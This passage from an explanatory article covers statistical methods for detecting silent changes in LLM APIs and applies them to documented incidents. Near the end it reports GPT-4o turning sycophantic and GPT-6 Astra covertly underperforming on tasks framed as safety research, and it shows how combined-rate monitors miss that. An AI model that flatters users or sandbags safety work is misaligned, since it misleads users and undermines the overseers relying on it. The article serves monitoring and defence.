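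The strength of this evidence depends on how precisely the baseline rate is known. If the true rate before the fall was exactly 58%, the standard error of the later rate is √(0.58 × 0.42/655), or 1.93 points, and the fall is about 2.1 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time. If the baseline was also estimated from 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points. The fall is then about 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 14% of the time.

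MarginLab's thresholds appear to treat the baseline as exact. For a later model, *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives thresholds of ±13.8 points for 50 runs, ±4.8 for 350 and ±2.3 for 1,400. The binomial formula with a perfectly known baseline gives about 13.8, 5.2 and 2.6, so none of the thresholds allows for error in the baseline. A commenter made the same objection in the Hacker News discussion of the January alert, copied on frontpage. The tracker also checks daily, weekly and monthly rates as results arrive, and as shown earlier, a nightly test at the 5% level has about an even chance of a false alarm within two weeks.

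However, the binomial formula probably overstates the noise if the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks every day. With the 3.2-point nightly standard error of the fixed task set used earlier, the same fall would be 4.5 standard errors from a baseline known exactly, or 3.2 standard errors from one based on equally few runs. Results for each task would show which estimate of the noise is closer, but the overall pass rate can't.

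Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, replied in the discussion that there had been a real fault that week in the harness, the software that wraps the model and runs its tools. The team had introduced it on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. He did not say how large its effect was.

The fault is unlikely to explain the whole drop. A drop from 58% to 54% over 655 runs means about 26 fewer passes. The fault was live for two or three days, or 100 to 150 runs, so to account for all 26, the pass rate on those days would have had to drop by 17 to 26 points. That should have crossed MarginLab's daily threshold of 14 points. The alert and the fault came in the same week, but the published numbers are not enough to establish that the fault caused the alert.

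More runs would have helped. In the same discussion, a co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of software tasks, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. On Hacker News, someone who appears to run the tracker called the daily intervals "not super useful" and said the current tests cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices. At that rate, the recommended 1,500 to 3,000 runs would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day. DailyBench, a similar project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

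### Detecting a change from one token

Chauvin and colleagues' own method, log-probability tracking, costs far less because it doesn't measure whether answers are right. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position in its answer it calculates a probability for every possible token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. To compare two periods:

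1. Send the prompt N times in each period and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value in that list.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring signs. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
5. Pool all 2N replies, divide them at random into two groups of N, and recalculate S. Repeat this many times.

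The p-value is the share of random divisions that give an S at least as large as the real one. This permutation test doesn't require a formula for the noise. The averaging matters because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, partly due to the batching effects described earlier.

To measure how small a change the method can detect, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. They trained some further, for as little as one step, and added random noise to others or deleted some of their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). With N = 10, they scored each method by the probability that it gives a higher statistic for an altered model than for an unaltered one. Log-probability tracking scored 91.5%, against 87.8% for a method that uses 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for one that compares the wording of longer answers.

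The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the larger advantage is in cost. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks costs $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $332 with the algebra questions. Log-probability tracking also detected smaller changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions did so only when about one in 16 was deleted. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of further training that takes less compute, because one step of it moved the weights of a small test model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training.

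### 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. A permutation test at the 5% level would have given over 200 false alarms a day, so they used a stricter rule. Each hour they calculated S between the latest 24 replies and the 24 before them, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

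The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download a fixed copy. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody confirmed the changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed cases, the false-alarm rate and the detection rate are unknown.

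The rule can detect only abrupt changes. If log probabilities moved steadily by 3 units over 30 days, neighbouring days would differ by about 0.1, far below the limit of 1.0. Comparing each day with a fixed baseline, or running a CUSUM on the distance from it, would reveal the slow movement. Chauvin and colleagues suggest exploring CUSUM as an alternative.

The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the working endpoints tested on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which raised the cost of the test. A provider could also recognise the prompt and return stored values.

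### Prompts on the border between two answers

A second method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), works without log probabilities. The 2026 paper "Token-efficient change detection in LLM APIs" sets it out in full, and Chauvin summarises it in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*. B3IT looks for border inputs, which are short prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the output. At temperature zero, a model usually gives the same first token every time, but for a border input, the rounding differences described earlier are enough to change it.

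The formula for choosing tokens explains why such prompts are so sensitive. If two tokens have scores a and b and the temperature is T, the probability of the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)/T))

When a = b, this probability is 50%. If an update raises a by 0.01, the probability at T = 1 rises only to 50.2%, which is too small a change to notice. At T = 0.01 it rises to 73%, which fifty one-token answers would usually be enough to detect.

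B3IT first sends the model thousands of short inputs, three times each, and keeps those that give more than one answer, called border inputs. It then sends the border inputs a few times at regular intervals and compares how often each answer appears. B3IT costs more than log-probability tracking, but it works on almost any API, and Chauvin reports that it performs far better than earlier methods for the same cost. Border inputs are also the prompts most sensitive to server load, so a baseline should cover busy and quiet hours.

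B3IT also found undisclosed changes, and one that turned out to have been announced by the provider, Together AI. In January 2026 Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Because of the announcement, this was not a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's definition.

### A change is not a decline

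Neither method shows whether a model has become better or worse. Both detect any difference in the first token, including differences caused by a software upgrade that doesn't affect the quality of answers. In one of the 37 cases, on the provider Chutes, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was a superficial change in how the system converts text to tokens.

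A team that logs a pass rate can still use an alarm from a one-token test, because the alarm's date doesn't come from the pass-rate data. The team can then test the pass rate at that date alone, which is more likely to detect a fall than searching over all dates. If the test finds no difference, the team can report that the model changed and give the largest fall in pass rate that its data can't rule out.

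Some declines also leave the first token unchanged. A provider could shorten long answers at busy times without affecting how they begin. The January fault in Claude Code was in the harness, so a one-token test sent directly to Anthropic's API would probably have missed it.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Three faults degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers, and in its worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ. The second was a wrong setting that corrupted some output. The third was an error in the software for Google's TPU chips that sometimes made Claude skip the most likely next token.

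Anthropic had its own evaluations and reports from users, but the problem looked like normal variation at first. According to Anthropic's postmortem, quoted in Willison (2025), the evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that picks the wrong file, notices and tries again can still pass the task, so the pass rate changes less than the number of errors.

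A test on an average pass rate would have had difficulty detecting the routing fault. If 16% of requests were misrouted and these succeeded 20 percentage points less often than the others, the average would fall by 3.2 points. The running example's CUSUM takes more than 29 days on average to detect a fall of that size. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the average would have fallen by only about 9 points, and only during the worst hour. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) puts the share of Claude Code users affected at roughly 30%, so a monitor using a single account could easily have been unaffected.

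The corrupted output would have been much easier to detect by counting unexpected characters. Anthropic's postmortem describes Thai or Chinese characters appearing in answers to English prompts. The normal rate of such characters is close to zero, so a sequential test could have raised an alarm after a handful of cases, provided the monitor sent enough requests to the affected servers.

The date of recovery depended on where a customer used Claude. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the first routing fix to 4 September, but the fix was not complete on Google's Vertex AI until 16 September or on Amazon's Bedrock until 18 September. In an offline test, the correct end date for the fault could therefore be two weeks later on Bedrock records than on records from elsewhere. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025),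 marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

### Three changes to Claude Code

A similar series of problems followed in spring 2026, this time in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
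- On 26 March it began to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug then kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. It removed this on 20 April.

The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic had tested the length instruction for several weeks without seeing any loss, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it later ran a broader set.

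MarginLab's tracker missed the problems too. *The Claude Code Nerf*, published on 7 April, notes that the tracker still showed "Nominal", and a Hacker News commenter whose comment is copied on frontpage saw the same status at about that time. According to Anthropic's dates, the first two changes had been live together for nearly two weeks by then.

The sizes of the smallest detectable falls explain part of this. The table assumes 50 runs a day, 80% power as before, a baseline of 58% known without error, and a known date for each change. The last column uses the fixed task set, which has a nightly error of 3.2 points.

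| Change | Days live | Runs | Smallest detectable fall | With the fixed task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort | 34 | 1,700 | 3.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Lost reasoning | 15 | 750 | 5.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Length limits | 4 | 200 | 9.8 points | 4.5 points |

Anthropic says its own tests showed "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort, which may well mean a drop of less than 3.4 points. If the length limits lowered the pass rate by 3 points, a monitor with newly drawn tasks would have needed about 42 days to detect the drop reliably, but Anthropic removed the limits after four days.

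Running more benchmark tasks would hardly have helped detect the lost-reasoning bug. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an automated benchmark normally works through each task without a pause. To catch it, a monitor would have needed a task that stops for more than an hour and then resumes.

Other series would probably have shown all three changes. Lower effort made Claude Code noticeably faster, so response times should have dropped on 4 March. The length limits should have shortened answers at once. The lost reasoning also stopped the system from reusing stored input, so resumed sessions should have cost more. Anthropic believes this failure to reuse input is why some users reached their usage limits early. A CUSUM on any of these measures could have raised an alarm within days. As with the one-token tests, the alarm would have shown only that something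 had changed, and the team would then have had to test the quality of the work.

### An audit of one company's own logs

Claude Code stores a full transcript of each session on the user's computer. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Stella Laurenzo, AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 of these sessions, containing 234,760 tool calls, to find out when and how the agent's behaviour had changed. Users were complaining at the time that, among other things, it edited files without reading them first. Logs of this size could reveal changes far too small to detect from 50 tasks a day, even after allowing for the fact that actions within a session tend to be similar.

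Such a record is harder to interpret than a fixed test. Laurenzo's projects may have changed over those months, and a more complicated project can make the same agent look worse. In early March, Anthropic also began leaving the model's reasoning out of local transcripts by default, so the amount of recorded reasoning could fall even if the model was thinking as much as before. Her team had set reasoning effort to its maximum for some time, so the new default effort level can't explain what the team saw while that setting was on.

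Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, also acknowledged a problem with a feature introduced on 9 February that let the model decide how long to think. On some turns, the model had not thought at all. Anthropic's later account does not include this among its three causes. The complaints were therefore right that the product had changed, but outsiders still can't say how much of Laurenzo's result came from each cause.

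### A metric nobody was logging

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the standard evaluations had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version in a comparison seemed to like it. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tested for sycophancy.

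No change-point test on those series would have warned the team of the problem, because none of the series got worse. A CUSUM for detecting falls in user approval would have stayed near zero. A CUSUM for detecting rises might have raised an alarm, but the team would probably have read it as an improvement.

With a suitable metric, OpenAI would have needed very little data to detect the change. Suppose that, when prompts invite the model to agree with a bad plan, the old version agrees 10% of the time and the new one 30%. These rates are invented, but users would notice a change of that size. Sending 60 prompts to each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so OpenAI could have run the comparison before the release. After the release, a sequential test on 50 such prompts a day would have detected the change in a day or two, whereas OpenAI began withdrawing the new version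 after three days.

### The same work under two descriptions

A model's behaviour can also shift on only one kind of request within a series that a team already logs. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI gave its models matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

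Suppose a team replaces a model that completes 16% of items under both descriptions with one that has Astra's results, and a tenth of the team's items concern safety research. The overall completion rate would fall from 16% to 15.4%. Detecting that fall with 80% power would take about 29,000 graded items, even if the baseline were known exactly. If the team instead gave the new model matched items under both descriptions and logged the results separately, it could detect the 6-point gap with about 490 items under each description, or 20 days of testing at 25 of each a day. Both numbers would be higher in practice because items from the same task tend to pass or fail together.

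The combined rate can even rise while the rate for safety research falls. If the old model completed 12% of items under both descriptions and the team's items are split evenly between them, switching to a model with Astra's results raises the combined rate from 12% to 13% but lowers the rate for safety research from 12% to 10%. A CUSUM on the combined rate would then indicate an improvement. A CUSUM on the nightly difference between the two completion rates would detect the 6-point gap, and it would not respond to a change in ability that affected both rates equally.
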